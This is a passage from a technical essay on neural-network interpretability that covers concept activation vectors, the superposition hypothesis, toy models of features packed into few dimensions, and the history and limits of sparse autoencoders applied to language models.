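In their most worrying example, Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for features that dermatologists look for. With random skin images as the negative examples, the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. With images that lacked the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the CAV for regular blood vessels was now most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels. Both had been trained against the same negative examples, so both had probably learned something like "blood vessels are visible". Someone who looked only at the TCAV scores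 and their statistical significance would still have found them convincing, because the scores were mostly consistent across layers and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores.

They recommend computing CAVs in several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting which parts of the image a CAV depends on. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats a CAV as a random vector whose distribution depends on both the concept images and the other images.

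The examples are also a security risk. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that small changes to the concept images can alter the result without any change to the network, and could make stripes appear unimportant for zebras or corgis important for honeycombs. An auditor who uses TCAV therefore has to trust the source of the concept images as well as the method.

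### From one kind of image to another

TCAV often needs a direction to carry over between very different images, since the striped examples may be fabrics and wallpapers while the photographs under study show animals. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested this transfer in 46 vision models. For the change from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within each kind of image, they paired similar examples of two and three and measured whether the offset from two to three pointed the same way across pairs. They then compared the average offset from one kind of image with the individual offsets in another.

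Within one kind of image, the offsets from two to three were more parallel than those between random pairs in every model. A difference between the groups' averages is enough to produce this, as the shuffled word pairs showed. Comparing offsets across kinds of images is the real test, and there the alignment exceeded the random baseline in only 47% of cases. The figure was 82% for ancient to modern and 18% for dry to wet. In a model trained only on labelled photographs, the direction computed from images of dots had an average cosine of 0.50 with the offsets for dots and 0.04 with those for fingers. Models trained to match images with captions did better, and one had averages of 0.68 and 0.28.

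Sonthalia and colleagues measured offsets in the models' final outputs, while TCAV usually works on earlier layers, so their figures do not translate directly into error rates for TCAV. Their results do suggest a check that the original TCAV procedure lacks. Before relying on a CAV trained on striped fabrics, a researcher could test whether it also separates striped animals from plain ones.

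## What evidence did the theory of superposition start from?

A researcher has to choose a concept and supply examples of it before computing a concept activation vector. The theory of superposition came from research that instead started with a network's neurons and examined what each one responded to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours of such work, mainly on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, but most of their examples were single neurons. They called this claim speculative, along with their claims that the connections between features form understandable circuits and that similar features appear in different networks.

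### A car among the dog neurons

The researchers had strong evidence of what some neurons detected. One family of neurons responded to curves, with each neuron responding to a different angle. Images optimised to excite these neurons showed curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. The researchers could also work out a procedure for detecting curves from the incoming weights, and when they set weights by hand to follow it, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

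Other neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. One fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it did not seem to be detecting something cats and cars have in common.

Olah and colleagues thought they had seen how such neurons form. One layer of InceptionV1 had a car neuron, which responded to windows above wheels. The next layer had no car neuron, and the first one fed instead into several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They named this "superposition" and suggested that it saves neurons, since later layers can still separate the two as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. They also noted that a space with many dimensions has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. But they showed only one such circuit, and they did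 not demonstrate that a later layer recovered the car signal from these neurons.

### Five observations

Two years later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, developed the idea into a theory. They listed five observations as motivation:

- Word vectors support arithmetic such as king − man + woman = queen. A "but see" after this example refers readers to Levy and Goldberg's criticism.
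- Similar arithmetic, and directions with a clear meaning, also exist in the latent spaces of GANs.
- Many single neurons respond to an understandable property of the input.
- Different networks contain similar neurons.
- Many other neurons respond to unrelated things.

"Toy Models of Superposition" does not list linear probes or CAVs as evidence, although Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both it and the paper that introduced TCAV. Probes would have been relevant evidence because they measure the inner layers of trained networks. Evidence from word vectors and GAN latent vectors does not, since word vectors have no inner layers and a GAN's latent vector is its input.

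The listed evidence also doesn't match the claim it is meant to motivate. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear when its activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Word analogies concern offsets, which were only partly consistent even for verb endings, and the GAN experiments concern steering. An understandable neuron shows that one feature has its own direction, but not that the rest of the activation is a sum of such features. Similar neurons in different networks suggest that features are not accidents of one training run, but that is little evidence of linearity.

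Only the neurons with mixed meanings suggest superposition, and they can also arise without it. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores "cat" along (1, 1) and "car" along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but this isn't superposition, because the layer has as many dimensions as features and the two directions are perpendicular. Superposition does imply mixed neurons, since if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to two of them. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two ideas and gives some of the history of mixed neurons. In 2020, for example, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

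### Three arguments for linearity

Elhage and colleagues also gave theoretical reasons, independent of these observations, to expect linear representations. Most of a network's computation is linear, with simple nonlinear steps in between, and they thought this favoured such representations in three ways.

A network might represent features as directions for three reasons. First, a neuron can detect a pattern by multiplying its inputs by a template of weights and adding up the results. The better the input matches the template, the larger the sum, so the neuron's activation measures how strongly the pattern is present. Second, if a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can select it with suitable weights in a single step, whereas a nonlinear code might take several layers to read. Third, directions may help a network generalise, because once the next layer has learned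 to respond to a direction, it can respond in the same way to inputs unlike those it was trained on.

These arguments apply to image classifiers as much as to language models, so they give a better reason than word analogies did to expect directions in a new kind of network. They are still arguments rather than measurements. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that networks can use nonlinear codes across several layers, but their intuition was that such codes are generally inefficient. They also noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature, as the Othello probes illustrated a year later.

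Garg and colleagues quote the argument about the next layer as an example of treating the sum claim and the classifier claim as equivalent. The two claims are no longer equivalent once a layer stores too many features.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues wanted to find out whether a network could store more features than it has dimensions. They needed to know the true features, so they used artificial data with features they had chosen themselves. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted this was slightly circular. Their data imitates the neurons of such a network. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1.

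The toy network compresses the n numbers into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the features' directions, so h is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and adds a constant, the bias. The function ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, with each feature i weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

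L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over features and inputs.

Without the ReLU, the network kept the m most important features, gave them perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were usually active, but stored more than m features when they were rarely active. In one experiment with two dimensions and five features of differing importance, it kept two features when all five were always active. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

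The simplest case, two features in one dimension, shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Let their directions be 1 and −1, with no bias. If only the first feature is active, with strength 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the two dot products are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the −0.8 into zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If both features have strength 0.8, they cancel, and the network outputs zero for both.

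Whether sharing the dimension is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. Suppose the features are independent, equally important and each active 10% of the time. The average squared error from sharing is then about 0.003, compared with 0.031 if the network kept one feature perfectly and always output the average value of the other. Sharing remains better until each feature is active about 57% of the time. Elhage and colleagues made similar calculations and also trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances. In both, the best solution switched abruptly between ignoring the extra feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension.

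### The pentagon

The pentagon shows what a network gains and loses by packing features more tightly. Its five features are unit vectors in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at full strength, its vector's dot product is 1 with itself, 0.31 with each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 with each of the other two vectors. A bias of −0.31 removes the false signal from the neighbours, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. The bias also lowers the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69.

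The table gives the output for one or two active features, each with a strength of 1.

| Active features | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 | Reading for 4 | Reading for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are present together, each adds 0.31 to the other's reading, which offsets the bias. Two features that are not neighbours nearly cancel. Each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each, and the bias removes only one of these, leaving 0.31. The network's output therefore shows feature 2, which is absent, instead of the two features that are present.

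If each feature is active 10% of the time, about 80% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and only about 9% have exactly two, which are not neighbours. If each feature is active half the time, 16% of such inputs have exactly one active feature, and the pentagon works badly.

The trained networks partly corrected the weak reading of 0.69 by making the vectors longer than 1. In this example, a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45 would restore the reading of a single full-strength feature to 1, but the false reading when features 1 and 3 are active would rise from 0.31 to 0.45.

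Larger toy networks combined several small arrangements of this kind. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, groups of features formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, with each group perpendicular to the others. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these neat shapes were at least partly specific to the toy model.

### What the toy model assumes

The experiments showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, and that it can learn to do so through ordinary training. A purely linear network, by contrast, never benefits from superposition. Another experiment showed that a small network can also compute with features in superposition, in this case by taking their absolute values.

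The toy model cannot show that real networks represent features as directions, because the equation h = Wx already makes every feature a direction. Sparsity is also an assumption, though a plausible one, since most text does not mention any given person and most parts of a photograph do not contain a dog's head. The toy model is trained to reconstruct every feature, whereas a language model benefits from storing a feature only if the feature improves its predictions. The toy model also reads each feature with the same vector that stores it, so it cannot reproduce the cases in which Garg and colleagues proved that the two vectors differ. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

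In the main experiments the features were also independent, but some later ones used correlated features. When pairs of features were always active together, the network gave the two members of a pair perpendicular directions if it had room and neighboring directions if it did not. If the features were also active often enough, it merged each pair into a single direction, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. With six features in two dimensions, the features in all three pairs stayed separate when they were active less than about 5% of the time, and all three pairs merged above about 25%. Many concepts in real data occur together, such as smiles and open mouths in photographs of faces, so a direction in a real network could stand for a merged pair even if the theory is right.

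### How many features fit?

The pentagon stores two and a half features per dimension. Garg and colleagues worked out how high this ratio can go if a layer stores features as a sum of vectors, one per feature, and a linear probe must read each feature to within an error ε. They allowed at most k of the m features to be active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. If every vector has length one and the dot product of any two is smaller than ε/k in absolute value, the active features together change any reading by less than k × ε/k = ε. For a fixed ε, random vectors meet this condition if the layer has at least on the order of k² log m neurons.

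According to their proof, about 23,000 neurons are enough for a million features if ten are active at once and the allowed error is 0.5. A trillion features would only double that number, to about 45,000. But allowing 20 of the million features to be active at once would quadruple it, to about 91,000. The number of features active at once is therefore a much tighter constraint than the total number. These neuron counts are enough to keep the error within the limit for every possible combination of active features. For most combinations, the disturbances from different features partly cancel, so fewer neurons would be enough.

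Garg and colleagues also proved that linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons, so no other choice of vectors does much better. For features that are either present or absent, the limit is essentially the same even if each probe has a bias and an increasing activation function. The ReLU and bias in the toy network therefore don't avoid the limit in general, although they help greatly in small cases such as the pentagon.

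These results remove one objection to superposition, that a layer might not have room for enough features. They assume that the features are sparse and that the layer stores them as a sum, so they do not show how many features any actual model has. Even if a layer has room for a million features, the next layer may not be able to use them all at once. As Garg and colleagues point out, a layer with 4,000 neurons amounts to only 4,000 probes, so it must do more than extract features one by one.

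### Are neurons as mixed as they seemed?

In 2026 researchers returned to the neurons with mixed meanings, which had done most to suggest superposition. One of them, Cammarata, had helped to discover the original example, the car circuit in InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and Olah misread it. They had assumed that later neurons recover the car from the group of dog neurons, but Cammarata says nothing reads that combination. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second.

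Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools for studying it. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were understandable, but after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. The size comparison is a stronger argument than the reinterpretation of one circuit, because it tests a prediction of the theory.

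For language models, the essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth into neighbouring territory and counts it as orderly, but a stricter judge might call the result a mixture. Cammarata also warns against treating the percentages as precise.

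Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this difficulty by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. They also found that changing a single neuron usually doesn't make the model get a fact wrong. Facts are spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

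Tigges and colleagues accept, however, that some neurons are truly polysemantic, meaning that they mix concepts. To support their case that neurons are manageable units, they also tested how few a model needs at a time. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the part of the network that sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only some of its neurons. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed when the same rise in error was allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. That makes large models harder to study neuron by neuron, though it doesn't show that any single neuron mixes concepts.

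Even if every neuron in a language model stood for a single concept, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model, because each neuron adds a multiple of its own vector to the running total that later layers read. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 14,336 of these neurons, but the running total has only 4,096 dimensions. If just a third of one layer's neurons stood for different concepts, the model would have more concepts than dimensions, and their vectors could not all be perpendicular. The 2026 findings therefore weaken the case for superposition among the neurons, but they are compatible with superposition in the running total.

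## How did sparse dictionaries get from word vectors to language models?

If a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, nobody can find them all by looking at its neurons or any other set of perpendicular directions. The usual way to look for them is sparse coding, also called dictionary learning. It takes a large collection of vectors and looks for a set of directions, called the dictionary, so that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Olshausen and Field developed it in the 1990s to model how the brain's visual cortex might represent images. Researchers first applied it to language through word vectors, several years before "Zoom In" named superposition in image classifiers.

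### Several meanings in one vector

The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but an embedding has only one vector for it. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate meanings would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie as clothing) + α₂v(tie as drawn match) + …

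Each meaning is weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. Suppose "tie" refers to clothing in 75% of its occurrences and to sport in 25%, and the two meanings have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vector for "tie" is then (0.75, 0.25). Its cosine is 0.95 with the clothing sense and 0.32 with the sporting one, so a rare meaning has only a small effect on the word's vector.

This is a version of the sum claim. Arora and colleagues explained it with a model in which a slowly drifting topic vector generates the text, and a word is more likely to appear if its vector has a large dot product with the current topic. In this model, averaging the vectors of the words around every occurrence of "tie", and then applying a linear transformation that is the same for all words, gives the vector for "tie". That average is a weighted sum of the average for the clothing occurrences and the average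 for the sporting ones, each weighted by its share of the occurrences. A linear transformation preserves weighted sums, so the vector for "tie" is also a weighted sum of one vector for each sense.

To test this, they created ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing every occurrence of either word in Wikipedia with a made-up one. They trained a vector for each made-up word and compared it with the sum that the theory predicted. For GloVe, the cosine averaged 0.91 with 10 such pairs and was still 0.77 with 30,000, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. This is a strong test because the researchers knew the true meanings and their frequencies in advance.

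For real words they had to approximate the meanings, so they built a vector for each sense from its definition and examples in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. They then measured the cosine between the word's vector and the closest weighted sum of its sense vectors. It averaged between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding. Three random vectors in 300 dimensions would give about 0.1, but that baseline is easy to beat because any text about ties will have a vector that resembles the one for "tie". Definitions of closely related words would have made a harder comparison.

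### Two thousand atoms and a police lineup

Knowing that a vector is a sum does not reveal its parts, because infinitely many sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all words share the same parts, so that a clothing direction has to help build "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". They looked for m unit vectors A₁, …, Aₘ, which they called atoms of discourse, and weights α that minimise

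Σ_w ‖v_w − Σⱼ α_{w,j}Aⱼ‖²,

with at most k nonzero weights for each word w. For vectors of 300 numbers they settled on k = 5 and about 2,000 atoms.

The words nearest the five atoms for "tie" were trousers and blouse; season and teams; scoreline and goalless; wires and cables; and operatic and soprano. The last atom is a mistake, and the researchers say the algorithm often gets the last one or two wrong. They chose the dictionary's size by running the algorithm several times from different random starting points. At 2,000 atoms, a large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another. Sparse autoencoders later did much worse on this check.

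They also compared the method with people, in a test they called a police lineup. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total and had students describe each sense with eight related words. One sense of "bat" was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". A program or a person was then given a word and 20 candidate senses, and had to pick out the true ones. When the algorithm picked four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who had used English as a second language for seven to ten years performed similarly.

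The lineup is weaker evidence for the atoms than it looks. The 2,000 atoms were too coarse to separate all the senses in WordNet, so each candidate's score combined its similarity to an atom with its similarity to the word's own vector. The algorithm could therefore pick some true senses just because their descriptions resembled the word.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues had already applied sparse coding to word vectors in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), to produce better inputs for language software. They penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values rather than limiting the number of nonzero weights. This L1 penalty, which sparse autoencoders later used too, pushes small weights to zero. Their method turned GloVe vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000, of which 91% were zero. That left about 270 directions per word, compared with Arora and colleagues'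 five.

The sparse vectors scored higher than the originals on most of the language tasks tested, by 4.2 points on average. People also found their individual entries easier to understand. Judges saw five words, four of which scored highest on one entry, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Judges were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones, where guessing would give 20%. But the original entries are a weak baseline, because most word vectors are trained in a way that gives the axes no special role.

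### Faces and captions

In *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Goh (2016) combined work on images and words. He cited White's smile vector and the face edits by Upchurch and colleagues as evidence that directions have meanings, and Arora and colleagues for sparse structure in word vectors. Goh reasoned that if directions are meanings, it is "a small leap" to suppose that the whole vector is a sum of them. The leap is larger than that, because steering along a direction can work even when the whole vector is not a sum of meaningful directions.

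Goh ran k-SVD, the algorithm that Arora and colleagues had used, on the latent vectors of a variational autoencoder trained on celebrity faces. Adding the resulting atoms to other faces changed their head angle, lighting, facial hair or expression. Nobody had labelled these attributes, so this was an early case of finding directions before naming them.

The second experiment used NeuralTalk2, a system that turns a photograph into a vector and the vector into a caption. For a photograph of a woman holding a dog, the caption mentioned a cat, and the vector broke down into atoms that Goh labelled "dog", "holding a cat", "woman at counter" and "girl/woman and cake". For another photograph, the caption left out some Lego figures, but decomposing the vector revealed an atom for skateboarders, which was apparently how the system had represented the figures.

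The atoms did not always combine as a sum would suggest. Combining "statue" with a man on a snowboard produced "a statue of a man riding a horse", and an atom for "a group of" turned aeroplanes into knives. Goh attributed the first error to the caption generator, which had not been trained on a statue on a snowboard. That may be right, but if so, the captions are a poor guide to what the vector contains. The evidence consisted of selected examples, with no comparison against random dictionaries. Goh left open whether sparse coding was the true model of the data or only an approximation.

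### Inside a transformer

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the method to the inner layers of BERT, a language model that computes a separate activation for each word in its context. Olshausen was a co-author, so the group would have known about sparse coding without the word-vector papers. They cited Faruqui and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and a 2019 paper on word vectors by Zhang and colleagues, who included Chen and Olshausen, but they did not cite Goh.

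"Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning" (Yun et al., 2021) proposed that a language model's activations break down into weighted sums of concepts, as word vectors do. It based this hypothesis on a decomposition of the word vector for "apple" into 0.09 dessert + 0.11 organism + 0.16 fruit + 0.22 mobile and IT + 0.42 other. The largest term, "other", is the unexplained remainder.

Arora and colleagues' explanation does not cover activations in a language model. A fixed word vector mixes meanings because it has to serve every context in which the word appears, but an activation is computed for one sentence, and the network can drop the meanings that don't apply there. Yun and colleagues reasoned that a later activation is a running total of what the earlier layers have added. This explains why an activation should be a sum, but not why the sum should have few terms or why those terms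 should be concepts.

The researchers learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT and required the weights to be zero or positive. One direction responded to the word "left". In the earliest layer, its weight was about the same whether or not "left" was a verb. By layer 2 the weight was higher for verbs, and by layer 4 a threshold on it separated verbs from other uses with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5. A copy of BERT trained further to label parts of speech scored 96.3, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers had picked the direction for its response to "left" and fitted a threshold for that word, while the other system handles every word. The change across layers is more informative, and suggests that the mixture of meanings that Arora and colleagues found in fixed vectors mostly disappears once the network has processed the context.

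Yun and colleagues also edited sentences to see what a direction responded to. One direction seemed to detect strings of adjectives and had a weight of 9.5 on a review that called songs "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". The weight was 9.2 when they substituted other positive adjectives, 8.2 with negative ones, and 6.2 with neutral ones such as "electronic". On an unrelated sentence it was 0. The direction therefore responded to opinions as well as grammar, so the label "consecutive adjectives" is incomplete.

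They judged the meaning of most directions from the 200 words with the highest weights. This can make a direction look more consistent in meaning than it is. Elhage and colleagues noted that many neurons in language models seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations but respond to other things at weaker ones.

### Who had read whom

The original version of "Toy Models of Superposition" did not cite any of this work, including that of Arora and colleagues and Goh's article on thought vectors. Elhage and colleagues credited the superposition hypothesis to "Zoom In" and to *Softmax Linear Units*, an earlier paper by many of the same people. They traced the idea of superposition in neural networks to two separate origins, neurons with mixed meanings and a proposal by Cheung and colleagues to store several whole models in one set of weights. Chen and Olshausen had co-written that proposal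 too.

In the current web version, Elhage and colleagues instead call the work by Arora and colleagues the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of, and say that Goh generalised it. They thank Trenton Bricken and Manjari Narayan for pointing them to work they had missed. The citations suggest that they arrived at superposition through neurons and learned about the word-vector version later. Goh, who co-wrote "Zoom In" and gave feedback on "Toy Models", may still have influenced them indirectly.

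The revised text also adds that assuming something like superposition had sometimes helped to find interpretable structure. This probably refers to Arora and colleagues and to Goh. *Notes from the original paper*, a reader's summary of "Toy Models", lists both among earlier works on superposition. The remark is true, but it is limited evidence that networks use superposition, because an algorithm that assumes sparse sums will find approximate ones in almost any data. Elhage and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they also added that superposition in their toy model is the "ground truth" and more than a useful interpretation after the fact.

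In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, three researchers at the company Conjecture, connected the theory to a practical method. In a comment on the web version of "Toy Models", they say that the paper inspired them to try a sparse autoencoder. They first tested it on artificial data built from known features, and it learned directions almost identical to the true ones. Their results on a small language model were inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or had not trained for long enough.

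By the following spring, Bricken was leading similar work at the AI company Anthropic. The company's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* credits Sharkey and colleagues. It also lists the paper by Yun and colleagues, then two years old, among progress of "the last few months".

| Work | What it decomposed | Earlier work it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Word vectors | Sparse coding in neuroscience |
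| Arora and colleagues | Word vectors | Word analogies; Faruqui and colleagues |
| Goh | Latent vectors for faces and captions | White; Arora and colleagues |
| Yun and colleagues | BERT activations | Faruqui, Arora, Zhang and their colleagues |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Artificial data, a small language model | "Toy Models" |
| Anthropic | Language model activations | "Toy Models"; Sharkey and colleagues |

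### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer, which is usually much wider than the activation it takes as input. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

for an activation x. The first line gives each hidden unit a strength, which is zero for most units. The second rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of W_d, which have length one and form the dictionary. Training minimises

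L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

averaged over many activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is the L1 penalty, which rewards using few units.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every concept it finds. Suppose an activation is exactly 2 times one dictionary direction. The best strength f minimises (2 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, f is 1.8 instead of 2. Some later SAEs, called TopK SAEs, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest units for each activation.

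Older sparse coding methods solve a new optimisation problem for every activation, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) must compute each feature's strength in a single step, as the network's next layer would. An SAE is therefore less likely to find features that the network itself could not extract. Anthropic considered this an advantage, though its researchers found SAEs more fragile than the older methods and more sensitive to training settings.

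They also had no principled way to choose the size of the dictionary, which merges concepts if it is too small and splits them if it is too large. Bricken and colleagues suggested choosing the size that minimises the information needed to write down both the dictionary and the strengths. On artificial data, the curve of this total against the reconstruction error bent sharply at the true number of features. They thought a similar bend in a real model would be significant evidence that it has "real features" to find. At that point their decompositions looked sensible, but they were not persuaded that these were more than "a convenient lens".

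### The dictionaries grow

Two groups published fuller results in autumn 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart, Sharkey and colleagues trained SAEs on two small Pythia language models. They had a larger language model describe each unit from the texts that activated it, then measured how well the description predicted how strongly the unit activated on other texts. The SAE directions scored higher than single neurons, random directions and the directions from principal and independent component analysis, especially in early layers. These comparisons were much better than those in earlier dictionary studies.

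In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. Most of their analysis used a dictionary of 4,096 directions. When a colleague rated units without knowing which were neurons and which came from the SAE, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability and the median SAE unit scored 12. Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, and the rest was lost because the dictionary missed information that the model used.

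*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest SAE had about 34 million units, although about 65% of them never became active. On average, fewer than 300 units were active at a time, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. One unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text. This transfer from text to images is hard to explain as a mere association between words.

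In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured how much a model's performance depends on what such dictionaries leave out. They put the reconstructions from a 16-million-unit SAE back into GPT-4, which then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A sum of dictionary directions can therefore capture most of the variance in an activation and still leave the model much worse at predicting text.

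### What an SAE finds in a random network

Like probes, SAEs need to be compared against a baseline from an untrained network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and scored the units with the same kind of automatic descriptions. The scores and standard measures of SAE quality were similar to those for trained models.

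A random network scrambles its input but preserves information about which words it received. Individual words are rare, so an SAE can find units that each respond to one word, and these units are easy to describe. Bricken and colleagues had already run their own SAE on a model with random weights. They found many units for single words but could make no sense of most of the others, and concluded that training had created a richer structure than the words alone could account for. This is a fair defence of SAEs, and the Golden Gate Bridge unit supports it, but it relies on researchers' judgement of what counts as richer. It also means that a high average interpretability score is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

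For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. They fixed either the dictionary directions or the pattern of activity at random values and trained the rest. These baselines came close to ordinary SAEs on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of how well a few units identify a concept (0.69 against 0.72). They did slightly better on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). In an artificial setting with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features.

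The random baselines still contained trained parts, which could learn to make good use of the fixed ones, so the baselines' success does not prove that the directions in an ordinary SAE are meaningless. It does show that the usual scores, which had been much of the evidence for the learned directions, do not distinguish them well from random ones. The 9% figure is harder to rebut, because it contradicts the encouraging result that Sharkey and colleagues had obtained on simpler artificial data.

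### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a model has one true set of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 units on a layer of Llama 3 8B, varying only the random starting values. The runs shared about 30% of their features. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, but Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break activations down rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

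The sum claim could be true even if the overlap between runs is low. The uniqueness theorem in "A Testable Theory of Atomic Features" covers only exact sums, while SAEs reconstruct activations approximately and may stop at a poor solution. If the dictionary is too small, each run could also learn a different part of a much larger set of true features. In that case, the shared features would be the most trustworthy, and a researcher could find them by training several SAEs. But someone who has trained only one cannot tell which of its units another run would reproduce.

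The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong directions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes how an SAE may have a unit that seems to detect words starting with S but does not activate on "short", because a separate unit for the word "short" also encodes that it starts with S.

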